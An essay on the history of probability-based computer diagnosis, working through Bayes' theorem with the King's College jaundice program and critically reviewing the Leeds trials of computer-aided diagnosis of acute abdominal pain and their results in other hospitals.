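# Probability-based computer diagnosis and the role of the clinician, from the 1970s to 2026

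## How a computer turns symptoms into diagnostic probabilities

In computer-aided diagnosis, a program suggests diagnoses, or gives their probabilities, and a clinician makes the decision. The programs of the 1960s and 1970s took a patient's findings (symptoms, signs on examination, test results) and returned a list of diseases with a probability for each. By the early 1970s, British hospitals were trying such programs on newly admitted patients. In some of those trials, the program was right more often than senior doctors. The best known of these took place in Leeds, on patients with acute abdominal pain.

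Few of these systems entered routine use by ordinary staff without a research team to run them. Their builders and critics mostly agreed, for different reasons, that doctors should keep making the diagnosis and choosing the treatment. The question of who should make these decisions has returned with the risk scores that hospitals calculate from electronic patient records and with language models that answer medical questions in ordinary prose. Judging these arguments requires some understanding of where the probabilities come from and what can make them wrong.

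### Bayes' theorem

The usual starting point is Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science* in 1959, which splits a doctor's reasoning into three steps. The doctor lists the diagnoses that the findings allow, ranks them by probability, and picks the action with the best expected result. Fieschi and Gouvernet laid out the same steps some forty years later in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*. In November 1959, Ledley and Lusted wrote in *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* that few studies existed and that much work remained in trying the methods under practical conditions. Warner, Toronto and colleagues soon applied the ranking step to congenital heart disease in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*.

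That ranking step uses Bayes' theorem, a rule from the eighteenth century for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words: take how common each disease is among patients of this kind, multiply it by how often people with that disease have the findings in question, and then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. As a formula, for a disease $D_i$ and a set of findings $F$:

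$$P(D_i \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D_i)\,P(D_i)}{\sum_j P(F \mid D_j)\,P(D_j)}$$

The term $P(D_i)$ is the prior probability, which is how likely the disease is before the findings are considered. $P(F \mid D_i)$ is the likelihood, which is how often the findings occur in patients who have the disease. The result on the left is the posterior probability. The sum in the denominator covers every disease on the list and only scales the posteriors so that they add up to one.

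The mathematics is not controversial. Spicer (1980), in *Test reduction*, gave Bayes' theorem, as used in diagnosis, much the same standing as Pythagoras's. The theorem is useful in medicine because textbooks describe how often hepatitis causes itching, and a doctor with an itching patient can use it to work out how likely hepatitis is to be the cause. The prior probability of a disease needs only a count of past patients. Bland, in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, describes it as the proportion of times that doctors have made the diagnosis.

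### Four findings and four diseases

A program for diagnosing jaundice, the yellowing of skin and eyes that comes with many liver and bile duct disorders, is a good example because one of its builders published a calculation small enough to follow by hand. By 1968, the Liver Unit at King's College Hospital in London had noticed that diagnosis was not getting easier, even though doctors had more and more information about each patient. *The Diagnosis of Jaundice by the Computation of Probabilities* (Knill-Jones, 1975) describes the program the unit built in response.

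The most important decision was whether the jaundice was "surgical" or "medical". Surgical jaundice is caused by a tumour or a gallstone blocking the bile ducts outside the liver. Medical jaundice, which does not need a surgeon, is caused by hepatitis, a reaction to a drug, or primary biliary cirrhosis (a slow destruction of the small ducts within the liver). These diseases can look much alike. In *Use of Computer-assisted Model in Diagnosis of Drug Hypersensitivity Jaundice*, Stern, Maxwell and colleagues (1973) found that 21 of 374 jaundiced patients at the unit were hypersensitive to a drug, and that their features were often hard to tell from those of viral hepatitis or a tumour.

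Knill-Jones imagines a jaundiced patient with four findings: weight loss, abdominal pain, itching and a new distaste for cigarettes. For each of four diseases, the table gives the likelihood of each finding and, at the end of the row, the product of the four likelihoods.

| Disease | Weight loss | Abdominal pain | Itching | Off smoking | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug jaundice | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.022 |
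| Hepatitis | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.120 |
| Primary biliary cirrhosis | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| Tumour outside the liver | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.094 |

The products add up to about 0.247. Dividing each by that total gives hepatitis 48%, tumour 38%, drug jaundice 9% and primary biliary cirrhosis 5%. Hepatitis leads only because of the patient's distaste for smoking, since the tumour is slightly ahead on weight loss, pain and itching combined.

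For simplicity, Knill-Jones left the priors out of this table, which amounts to treating all four diseases as equally common. They were not equally common at King's, and his article lists how often each occurred in the 309 patients whose records supplied the program's data. The next table uses those frequencies as priors, a calculation added here to his example. His "hepatitis" is taken to mean acute viral hepatitis, and his two entries for jaundice caused by drugs are added together.

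| Disease | Frequency in the 309 cases | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, King's priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug jaundice | 7.5% | 9% | 3% |
| Hepatitis | 18.1% | 48% | 45% |
| Primary biliary cirrhosis | 5.8% | 5% | 1% |
| Tumour outside the liver | 25.6% | 38% | 50% |

The tumour is now the most probable diagnosis, so the suggested care changes from medical to surgical although the patient has not changed. The result is narrow, because the three medical diseases together still have a probability of almost exactly half, and a program that added them up before answering "medical or surgical" would report a tie. The result also depends on what counts as hepatitis. Including active chronic hepatitis would raise the prior for hepatitis from 18.1% to 26.2%, and with the same likelihoods it would again be the most probable diagnosis, at about 54%.

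The four findings favour hepatitis over tumour by about 1.28 to 1, so the tumour ranks above hepatitis only in a hospital where such tumours outnumber hepatitis cases by more than that ratio. King's had a specialised liver unit, and a nearby hospital may well have seen a different mix of cases. According to Fieschi and Gouvernet, Ledley and Lusted had already treated likelihoods as stable medical knowledge, valid for every practitioner, and priors as local figures that vary with place and season and need constant updating.

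Knill-Jones thought the danger was small for jaundice. No disease on his list was more than ten times as common as the rarest, and he argued that evidence from the tests "can easily swamp" the priors. That is right when there are enough findings. Two findings that each favour one disease by 4 to 1 together outweigh a tenfold difference in frequency. But the argument applies to patients with plenty of clear evidence, and the patients doctors most want help with are often those whose findings conflict.

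### The independence assumption

The example multiplies along a row, which is valid only if the findings are independent within each disease. Among patients with hepatitis, for instance, those who itch must be as likely as the others to have lost weight. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher call the model that assumes this independence "Simple Bayes" and say that most computer diagnosis of their time used it.

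Assuming independence is attractive because it requires far fewer numbers. The King's program could use up to 102 items of information for each patient. If every item were a plain yes or no, there would be about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations of answers, and without some simplifying assumption each disease would need a likelihood for every one of them. Independence cuts this to 102 likelihoods per disease, or 1,122 for the 11 diseases on the King's list. Even these were based on little data. Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited cause of mild jaundice, made up 2.9% of the 309 cases, or about nine people. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, names the lack of adequate data as the main practical difficulty with Bayes' theorem in medicine.

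Counting the same fact twice makes a disease look more probable than it is, and the error is easiest to see with odds. The odds on a disease after a finding are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the finding in patients with the disease divided by its likelihood in the others. If a disease has a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the program holds that same fact under two names, it multiplies by 4 twice. The odds reach 16 to 1 and the probability becomes 94%, although the second finding adds no information about the patient. Loss of appetite and a distaste for cigarettes might come close to being such a pair. A third near-copy would raise the probability past 98%.

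Real findings overlap only in part, so the error is usually smaller than this, but it still tends to make the probabilities too extreme. The ranking of diseases often stays the same, with the first-placed disease given too high a probability. A program can therefore name the right disease quite reliably and still give a poor estimate of how likely it is.

In *Medical Diagnosis Using Bayes Theorem*, Lincoln and Parker (1967) applied the theorem to liver disease without assuming that symptoms were independent, and thought their rate of correct diagnoses was high enough to justify more work. From the 1980s, Bayesian networks offered a more general way to handle symptoms that depend on one another. These models record in a graph which variables depend on which, as *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* explains.

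### How the jaundice program did

The King's team drew their questions from the patient's history, physical signs, routine laboratory results and a liver scan, all available within 48 hours of admission. They left out liver biopsy results. The final diagnosis, against which they scored the program, was based on biopsy, surgery and clinical outcome.

The team built the program on data from 309 patients and tested it on 65 new ones. The program revised the probabilities after each item and stopped once one answer passed 0.96 (odds of 24 to 1), which counted as a "certain" diagnosis. It reached a "certain" classification of medical or surgical for 52 of the 65 patients, and 49 of these (94%) were correct. Two of the three errors were patients with hepatitis whom the program classed as surgical. One had lost a great deal of weight and been jaundiced for a long time, which suggested a tumour of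 the pancreas, and the other had attacks of shivering, which suggested gallstones. The program also classified nine of the 13 "uncertain" patients correctly, so its accuracy across all 65 was 89%.

Choosing among 11 diseases was harder. In *Use of Sequential Bayesian Model in Diagnosis of Jaundice by Computer*, Knill-Jones, Stern and colleagues (1973) reported a diagnostic accuracy (the share of patients whose first-ranked diagnosis matches the final one) of 69%. Knill-Jones's 1975 article gives 71% for the same test group of 65, a difference of one patient.

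The program also needed surprisingly little information. With items taken in random order, the 52 "certain" cases used 34 of the possible 102 on average. When the program instead chose whichever item would reduce uncertainty fastest, the average fell to 14. Its measure of uncertainty was the one that information theory uses, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$U = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log 11}$$

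This equals 1 when all 11 diseases are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. A new patient starts at about 0.9, based on the King's disease frequencies. Knill-Jones concluded that once a case had reached an agreed stopping point, further tests would be wasteful, and the money should be spent on patients whose diagnosis was still uncertain.

Knill-Jones cites earlier work suggesting that clinicians usually diagnose 85 to 87% of jaundiced patients correctly, but does not say how many diagnoses they had to choose between. Stern, Knill-Jones and Williams (1974) compared the program with clinicians directly in *Clinician Versus Computer in the Choice of 11 Differential Diagnoses of Jaundice*. They gave the program and five clinicians the same information about 20 patients from general hospitals in the London area. The program was right in 70% of cases and the clinicians in 45 to 65%.

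This is weaker evidence for the computer than it looks. The program's first choice was correct for 14 of the 20 patients (70%), and the best clinician's for 13 (65%). The doctors also worked from written abstracts and could not question or examine the patients. When second and third choices counted, the doctors' scores rose more than the program's. A doctor whose second guess is usually right will order the test that finds the disease, and first-choice accuracy does not measure that. However, the program could not have scored above 90%, because two of the patients had diseases that were not among the 11 in the program. The doctors and the program also seem to have reached their answers differently, since the items that helped one most were mostly not those that helped the other.

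Most patients with jaundice never see a specialised liver unit, so a better test of the method was whether it worked elsewhere. Researchers now use the term "external validation" for testing a system on patients from places that did not supply its data. *Use of computer program for diagnosing jaundice in district hospitals* (1975) reports results for 135 patients from the liver unit and 84 from four district hospitals in south-east London.

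| | Liver unit | District hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| One of 11 diseases, all patients | 69% | 62% |
| One of 11 diseases, "certain" cases | 77% | 88% |
| Medical or surgical, all patients | 86% | 77% |
| Medical or surgical, "certain" cases | 95% | 95% |

Overall accuracy was lower in the district hospitals on both questions. Chance could account for much of the gap in groups of this size, but a program whose frequencies came from a specialised unit would be expected to do worse in district hospitals. These hospitals also saw more jaundice as a complication of other conditions, such as heart failure or blood poisoning, and the program had no entry for those. The paper proposes a longer list of diagnoses and separate databases for the two settings. The second proposal is in tension with Knill-Jones's view, published two months earlier, that differences in priors might not matter much for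 jaundice.

### Accuracy and calibration

The "certain" rows of that table raise the issue of calibration, which is separate from accuracy. Accuracy is how often the first-ranked diagnosis is right. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens, so about 80% of the diagnoses to which a program gives an 80% probability should be correct. A program that is right nine times in ten but gives a probability of 99% every time is accurate but overconfident. One that is right six times in ten and gives 60% every time is less accurate but well calibrated.

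The jaundice program's results on the medical or surgical question were consistent with good calibration. A calibrated program that stops once its probability exceeds 0.96 should make at most about two errors in 52 cases. The program made three, which Knill-Jones says "might be expected". A program with a true error rate of 4% would make three or more errors about one time in three. The 95% figure for both groups in the larger study is also consistent with good calibration.

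If the threshold in the 11-disease study was still 0.96, as Knill-Jones's account implies, no more than about 4% of "certain" diagnoses should have been wrong. In fact, 12% were wrong in the district hospitals and 23% in the liver unit at King's. Knill-Jones counts 116 "certain" cases in that study, so between 14 and 27 of them were errors, where a calibrated program would have made about five. His article compares the 88% accuracy in the district hospitals with the 89% in the first test, but omits the 77% at King's, where the program should have performed best.

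Overlapping findings are a likely cause, since they inflate probabilities in this way, and small numbers of patients with the rarer diseases would make the problem worse. The coarser question is easier to get right, because a program that mistakes drug jaundice for hepatitis still correctly classifies the case as medical. These errors could harm patients, because the "certain" label was meant to tell doctors when they could stop investigating, and nearly one in four "certain" diagnoses in the liver unit was wrong.

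### What the calculation leaves out

Bayes' theorem starts from findings that somebody has already collected. Someone has to ask the patient about cigarettes, decide how much weight loss counts as a symptom, and notice when an answer is unreliable. Lincoln and Parker called the precise definition of symptoms and diseases a "semantic obstacle", and a program relies on whatever the doctor decided. Fieschi and Gouvernet thought the most important limit of Ledley and Lusted's model was that it takes in all the findings at once and doesn't describe how a doctor gathers them. The King's program met part of this objection by suggesting the next test, though only from its own list.

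The list of diseases also comes from outside the formula. The formula divides 100% among the listed diseases even when the patient has none of them, and may give one as a "certain" diagnosis. Ledley and Lusted thought that most diagnostic errors came from leaving out a diagnosis the doctor should have considered, and the formula cannot detect such an omission. It also works poorly for patients with two illnesses at once.

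Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis*, say that a physician has to judge the consequences of a misdiagnosis and the implications for treatment, as well as which disease is most probable. Ledley and Lusted's third step takes these into account by putting a value on each outcome. Suppose that operating brings a benefit $B$ to a patient with a tumour and does a harm $H$ to one without. Operating is then the better choice when the probability of a tumour exceeds $H/(H+B)$. For the patient in the worked example, whose probability is 50%, operating is better only if the benefit is larger than the harm. Neither quantity can be obtained from the 309 records, and patients with the same probabilities may value them differently. The stopping point of 0.96 was a judgement of the same kind, and Knill-Jones accepted that many physicians would stop at a much lower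 probability when distinguishing acute hepatitis from a first episode of chronic hepatitis.

The third error among the 52 "certain" cases involved a woman with cancer of the gall bladder. The program classed her jaundice as medical, and the team counted this as a mistake because her jaundice was surgical by definition, although the cancer had already invaded her liver and no operation could have helped her.

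## The Leeds trials of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain, 1971–1975

Acute abdominal pain suited the Bayesian method better than jaundice did. It is common, and a handful of conditions cause nearly all of it. Doctors diagnose it mainly from the patient's account and a physical examination, and surgery often reveals the final diagnosis quickly. A University of Leeds group led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal chose the problem for these reasons. In January 1971 they began testing a program on emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds.

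The hardest decision on such a ward was usually whether to operate for appendicitis. An inflamed appendix can burst while doctors wait. But many patients with similar pain have nothing that needs surgery, and opening the abdomen of one of them is an unnecessary operation, called a "negative laparotomy".

### From the bedside to the printout

A program of this kind needs different doctors to describe the same patient in the same way. *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that when members of the Leeds team compared the histories and examination findings they had each recorded, they disagreed about as much as pessimistic earlier studies had led them to expect. The disagreement fell quickly after they agreed on definitions. Hasman's 1999 commentary on the Leeds work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, adds that the team dropped the items that doctors interpreted very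 differently.

The team estimated that faulty data caused a wrong diagnosis in at most 4.7% of 552 patients, and concluded that poor history-taking need not be the main cause of diagnostic error. This conclusion barely holds for the program itself, which was wrong about 8.5% of patients in what appears to be the same series, so faulty data could explain slightly more than half of its errors. The doctors whose agreement improved had also written the definitions, and a doctor in another hospital might interpret them differently.

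Doctors recorded the agreed findings on a structured form, which had the same items for every patient. Each possible answer had a three-digit code. According to Hasman, a research assistant rather than the doctor entered the data at first. Horrocks, McCann and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis*, describe a terminal in a busy clinical department, linked to an English Electric KDF9 computer. The team had found doctors to be reluctant and ineffectual users of computers, so they designed the system to require no computing knowledge. The doctor filled in one sheet in English and read another, and needed to understand only that the computer could be wrong.

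The program took its frequencies from 600 earlier patients with acute abdominal pain and applied Bayes' theorem, with the independence assumption, to seven categories. Six were diseases: appendicitis, diverticular disease, perforated ulcer, cholecystitis (an inflamed gall bladder), small-bowel obstruction and pancreatitis. The seventh was "non-specific abdominal pain", for patients in whom doctors found no cause.

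Herzig's (1976) master's thesis on Bayesian diagnosis reproduces one of the printouts. The patient was a woman over 70 who had had colicky pain in the centre of her abdomen for more than 48 hours. She was vomiting and constipated, her abdomen was swollen and had scars from earlier surgery, and her bowel sounds were overactive. The printout listed all her findings so that the doctor could catch coding mistakes, then gave a probability of 99.99% for small-bowel obstruction and 0.00% for each of the other six diagnoses.

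The program's past record appeared below the probabilities. Between 1971 and 1973 it had diagnosed small-bowel obstruction 21 times and been right 19 times, or 90%. One of the other two patients had pancreatitis, and the other had ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from a poor blood supply), which was not on the program's list of diagnoses. Some of the 21 diagnoses may have had lower probabilities than this patient's, so the record does not prove that 99.99% was too high. But the independence assumption tends to produce such extreme figures, and a doctor who read to the bottom of the page would have seen the more realistic figure of 90%.

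The same system was less accurate for some other complaints. Herzig's summary of the early results gives an accuracy of 91% for 376 patients with acute abdominal pain and 88% for 82 with disorders of the lower bowel. Accuracy was 64% for 50 patients with dyspepsia (indigestion), for which the database held only 175 earlier cases.

### The 1971 trial

The first full trial ran from 1 January to 1 December 1971 on the infirmary's professorial surgical unit. The team tried to include every emergency patient whose main complaint was abdominal pain that had begun within the previous week. The trial had 304 patients after the team excluded repeat admissions, a baby and an unconscious patient who could not give a history, and one patient whose diagnosis was still in doubt after an operation.

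Most of these patients saw a house surgeon (a newly qualified doctor) and then a registrar (a more experienced doctor still in training). Occasionally a senior registrar or a consultant (the specialist in charge) saw them too. The researchers noted each doctor's diagnosis and gave the computer the findings that the registrar recorded on first seeing the patient. They did not show the clinical team the computer's output, because it might have influenced treatment.

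The diagnosis on admission matched the final one in 44.8% of cases, though the admitting doctors saw patients earlier and had already sent many others home. House surgeons were right in 72.2% of the 266 cases in which they gave a diagnosis, and registrars in 77.0%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 of the 304 cases (79.6%), and the computer in 279 (91.8%).

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Most senior clinician right | Computer right |
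|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 149 | 117 | 136 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 75 | 84 |
| Cholecystitis | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Perforated peptic ulcer | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| All patients | 304 | 242 | 279 |

The computer could not have correctly diagnosed ten of the 25 patients it got wrong. Eight had conditions outside its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, a perforated bowel cancer or a ruptured blood clot in the spleen. For the other two, the doctors could not agree on the findings, so there was nothing to enter. Leaving out all ten would have raised its accuracy to 94.9%, or 279 of 294. The team preferred the lower figure, which included them, because doctors on a ward don't know in advance whether a patient has one of the listed diseases. This was the right choice,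 especially as all eight patients with unlisted conditions needed urgent surgery.

The results for appendicitis matter most for treatment. The senior clinicians diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, and the computer did so in six. The clinicians also missed ten of the 85 patients with appendicitis, while the computer missed one. The computer's lead therefore cannot be explained by the clinicians' caution, because a doctor who may reasonably accept some false alarms to avoid missing an inflamed appendix should miss fewer cases.

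The team also estimated that if they had "slavishly" followed the computer in choosing between appendicitis and non-specific pain, they would have performed six negative laparotomies and delayed no operation for appendicitis. The surgeons actually performed more than twenty negative laparotomies, and six patients with appendicitis waited over eight hours for a decision to operate. The estimate slightly favours the computer, because the computer had put one of the 85 in another category. It also assumes that a surgeon acts directly on the most probable diagnosis, but when the diagnosis is uncertain, surgeons may watch the patient for a few hours and examine them again.

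The report of the trial is less convincing on the program's probabilities. On average, the program gave the final diagnosis a probability of 84.7%. The team took this to mean that when the program was wrong, the correct diagnosis was usually its second choice. The average doesn't show this, because it would have been the same if the program had given 92.3% to each of the 279 diagnoses it got right and 0% to the other 25.

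### How much the comparison proves

The doctors in this trial were not unusually poor at diagnosis. The team pointed out that the writer of a leading textbook on the acute abdomen put his own accuracy at around 70%. The "most senior clinician" in the trial was usually the registrar, because consultants and senior registrars saw patients only occasionally. The trial is therefore good evidence that the program did better than registrars on this unit, but much weaker evidence that it did better than consultants.

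When a more senior doctor did see the patient, it was often some hours later, after the signs had become clearer. This put the computer at a disadvantage because it used only the registrar's first findings. But the two cases without agreed data suggest that the doctors sometimes discussed the findings before anyone entered them, and a registrar working alone in the middle of the night might have supplied worse data.

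Almost half of the patients had non-specific pain, so a program that always gave this diagnosis would have been right in 49% of cases. But the computer still did better than the senior clinicians among the 155 patients with other final diagnoses, getting 92% right compared with their 81%. The team also used the non-specific label for a few patients with identifiable conditions that did not need surgery, such as urinary infections.

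The doctors being tested helped decide the final diagnosis. Most diagnoses came from an operation, but the clinical team sometimes accepted a blood test as proof of pancreatitis. Patients who recovered without an operation went into the non-specific group, which would have included anyone whose mild appendicitis settled on its own. If the doctors tended to confirm their own first opinions, this would have favoured them over the computer, whose output they had not seen.

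All the patients came from one unit in the hospital where the program's builders worked, and the builders scored the results themselves. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, judged that studies of these systems for the acute abdomen suffered from poor design, bias, selective reporting and "statistical naivety". The 1971 trial is less open to that criticism than one might expect, because it enrolled patients as they arrived and counted cases the computer could not have diagnosed correctly as failures. But it could not show whether the program would work in another hospital, or whether doctors would treat patients better if they saw its output.

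### The stethoscope argument

The team's program was right more often than the doctors on the ward, but the team did not want it to make the diagnosis, and they left treatment entirely to the clinician. They had built it as an aid to the statistical analysis of large volumes of data, a task at which their earlier studies had found doctors relatively weak. In their report on the trial, they stressed that they had "not yet created a system of 'computer diagnosis'". Hasman quotes de Dombal's later version of the principle, that such systems should complement human weaknesses "instead of competing with human strengths".

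The team's main analogy for the computer was the stethoscope. They wrote that a doctor often listens to a patient's chest only to confirm what he already thinks. Sometimes the sounds are hard to interpret or conflict with his impression of the case, and he is free to disregard them. In some cases, they change his mind enough that he looks for more evidence, which leads him to the correct diagnosis. Nobody says the stethoscope made the diagnosis, and the team thought it was just as meaningless to say the computer took over the doctor's role.

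The Leeds program interpreted only the findings that the doctor had recorded on the form, and returned a ranked list of diagnoses with a probability for each. The stethoscope analogy is fair about who was in charge, but a stethoscope gives the doctor a new finding to interpret. The printout was closer to a second opinion from a consultant who read the same form and replied "appendicitis, 95%", which would certainly be a diagnosis.

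This difference matters most when the doctor and the computer disagree. A doctor who ignores a faint sound sets aside one piece of evidence because the rest outweighs it, but a doctor who ignores the printout rejects a calculation that has already weighed most of the evidence he has. The 1971 figures suggest that he would usually be wrong to reject it. The senior clinicians failed in 62 cases and the computer in 25. If they never failed in the same case, there were 87 cases in which only one of them was right, and the computer was right in 62 of those, or 71%. Any overlap in their failures would make the computer's share larger.

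A doctor could still have good reasons to override the program. The patient might have a disease that was not on the list, or an important symptom that the form had no space for. If doctors can recognise those cases, a doctor with a printout should do better than either the doctor or the computer alone, but most of the program's advantage disappears if they override it whenever it contradicts their first impression. The 1971 trial could not test which of these would happen, because the doctors never saw the output.

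The argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis because, as with jaundice, the decision to operate also depends on the benefits and harms of surgery for the particular patient, which the program did not take into account.

### Real frequencies and doctors' estimates

A doctor might be weak at statistical analysis because he does not know how often each finding occurs in each disease, or because he knows the frequencies but combines them badly. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) reports a trial that helps to separate the two. It analysed 472 patients with acute abdominal pain twice, once with the frequencies from the 600 real patients and once with probabilities that six clinicians had estimated.

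Some researchers hoped that expert estimates would make surveys unnecessary, because collecting 600 careful records takes a long time. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, a review of 58 systems, report diagnostic accuracy of 91.1% with real frequencies and 82.2% with estimates. The patients and the method of calculation were the same, so the difference of about nine percentage points came from the quality of the figures used.

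The lower figure is also close to the 81.2% that senior clinicians achieved unaided in the larger Leeds series of 552 patients. Exact calculation from the doctors' own estimates therefore seems to have been little more accurate than their ordinary judgement. If so, most of the program's advantage came from its records. The comparison is rough, because the program's false assumption of independence may have cancelled some of the benefit of exact calculation.

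The doctors' estimates may have been least reliable for the less common disorders, which an individual doctor rarely sees. The database must also have included few patients with these disorders. If its 600 patients had the same mix of diseases as those in the 1971 trial, only about eight had diverticular disease.

Other studies comparing doctors' estimates with counted frequencies gave mixed results. Herzig describes a 1965 experiment by Hirschfeld and Judge in which three cardiologists diagnosed 28 patients with heart disorders and also estimated the probabilities for a Bayesian calculation. The cardiologists' first choices were right in 50%, 64% and 68% of cases. Bayes' theorem was right in 43%, 43% and 39% with the same doctors' estimates, and in 50% with figures from the medical literature. Rogers and colleagues cite a comparison by Birk and others in which accuracy was 84% with probabilities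 from medical records and less than 70% with estimates. But they also cite work by Gustafson and others in which estimates did as well as counted frequencies and took less time and money to collect. Most of this evidence favours counting, although it does not rule out estimates for a problem that experts know well. Counting meant that the builders of such programs had to collect a large amount of data before they could start.

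### Why the doctors improved

In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients from a trial that ended in August 1972. The computer was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%, much as before. But the doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly during the trial, and the number of negative laparotomies dropped sharply. The share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed, these figures went back towards their earlier levels.

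A surgeon can reduce burst appendices by operating more readily, but this would normally mean more negative laparotomies. The fall in both suggests that the doctors were distinguishing more accurately between patients who needed surgery and those who did not.

The size of the fall in perforations is harder to attribute to diagnosis. Some appendices burst before the patient reaches hospital, and nothing done on the ward can prevent those perforations. In the 1971 trial, only six of 85 patients with appendicitis waited more than eight hours because a doctor had first put them in the non-specific group. Preventing every such delay would not by itself cut the perforation rate from 36% to 4%, although the doctors may already have been improving during that year. The percentages are probably also based on small numbers, since only about 28% of patients in the first trial had appendicitis.

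The trial had no comparison group of doctors working without the project over the same period, so other changes on the ward could have contributed. The return towards the old figures makes the project a more likely cause than a general improvement in care, which would have continued after August 1972. Other explanations are still possible. For example, junior doctors change posts often, and some of those on the ward after the trial may never have worked with the computer.

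In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1975), Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues reported the same pattern among staff who had not used the earlier system. After a two-month learning period, a simpler version of the program was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% over the first five months, then fell back towards its earlier level when the team withdrew the computer's feedback.

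The doctors' unaided accuracy rose by 11 points, nearly as much as the computer's 12-point lead over the senior clinicians in 1971. Because the doctors were unaided, the gain came from better judgement rather than from copying the computer's answer. Much of the program's potential benefit therefore seemed to be available by improving doctors' own diagnoses.

De Dombal and colleagues suggested two causes: the constant feedback doctors received about their diagnoses, and the discipline of communicating with a computer, which required them to ask every patient the same questions and commit to definite answers. Hasman also thinks that the form by itself improved performance, probably because doctors who used it collected more of the relevant information.

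The doctors' quick decline after the feedback stopped looks more like a lapse in effort or method than a loss of knowledge. If they had improved only by learning which findings point to appendicitis, they should have kept most of that knowledge. People may take more care over a diagnosis when they know that someone will soon compare it with the result. The 1975 study is more direct evidence for the effect of feedback than for the effect of the form, because the team took away the feedback.

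None of this shows that a computer has to provide the feedback. A clerk with a list of final diagnoses could tell each doctor every week how many he had got right, and the form works on paper. The Leeds team disagreed, concluding after three years that there was "no evidence" of comparable benefit from simple systems without a computer (reprinted in Herzig). That lack of evidence means little unless somebody has compared one group of doctors using only the form, a second also receiving feedback on their accuracy, and a third with the computer added. Sutton later credited structured data collection with much of the benefit and feedback with some of it, and recommended that future work focus on these instead of the computer.

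Under either explanation, the system was more demanding to run than the 1971 trial had suggested. The team concluded that the benefits appeared only after four to eight weeks of training, and only if doctors received regular feedback. A hospital would have to keep collecting final diagnoses and reporting them to its doctors, as a research team had done in Leeds. It could not switch the program off after its staff had learned from it for a few months. The team left open whether the system would work outside Leeds, and described the first attempts elsewhere as "modestly encouraging".

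## The Leeds program in other hospitals, 1976–1999

The program's best results came from a surgical ward in the hospital where its builders worked. By the mid-1970s they were also trying it in that hospital's accident and emergency department, where doctors had to decide which patients to admit. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) covers 1,537 patients seen there over 13 months. The team excluded 341 whose pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to another condition or had gone by the time they arrived. Doctors used a structured form to diagnose the other 1,196, and the computer then produced its own diagnosis. The team regularly told the doctors how well they and the computer had done.

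Among patients with surgical disorders, the doctors' accuracy rose from 40% before the study to 61%, closing about 70% of the gap with the computer's 69.9%. The share of patients sent home without ill effects rose from 20% to 39%. Other areas, such as gynaecology, improved less. Wilson and colleagues recommended "a simple postgraduate educational service, aided by a small computer".

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

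*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports the largest British test of the program, which took place in eight hospitals between the north-east of England and the south coast. De Dombal was a co-author, his Leeds group analysed the data, and two of the hospitals were in Leeds. More than 250 doctors took part. Each hospital had a small desktop computer, usually a Commodore PET or an Apple IIe, which compared new patients with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries.

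The study compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period before the computers arrived with 12,662 from a test period afterwards. The "first doctor" was a house surgeon in four centres and a senior house officer, one grade higher, in the others.

| Measure | Baseline | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis right | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis right after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
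| Inflamed appendices that had already perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Negative laparotomies per year | 313 | 174 |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Part of the gain in the first row came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave none fell from 14.0% to 2.0%. Among patients with a diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to about 67%, a gain of 14 points compared with 20 among all patients. A junior doctor who writes "appendicitis" because the form requires a diagnosis may understand the case no better than one who leaves the line blank.

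The surgical results are harder to explain in this way, because perforations and negative laparotomies both fell, as they had on the Leeds ward. Among patients with non-specific pain who came directly to the surgical wards, the share who had an unnecessary operation fell from 25.2% to 10.4%. In hospitals that admitted through the emergency department, it fell from 9.5% to 5.6%.

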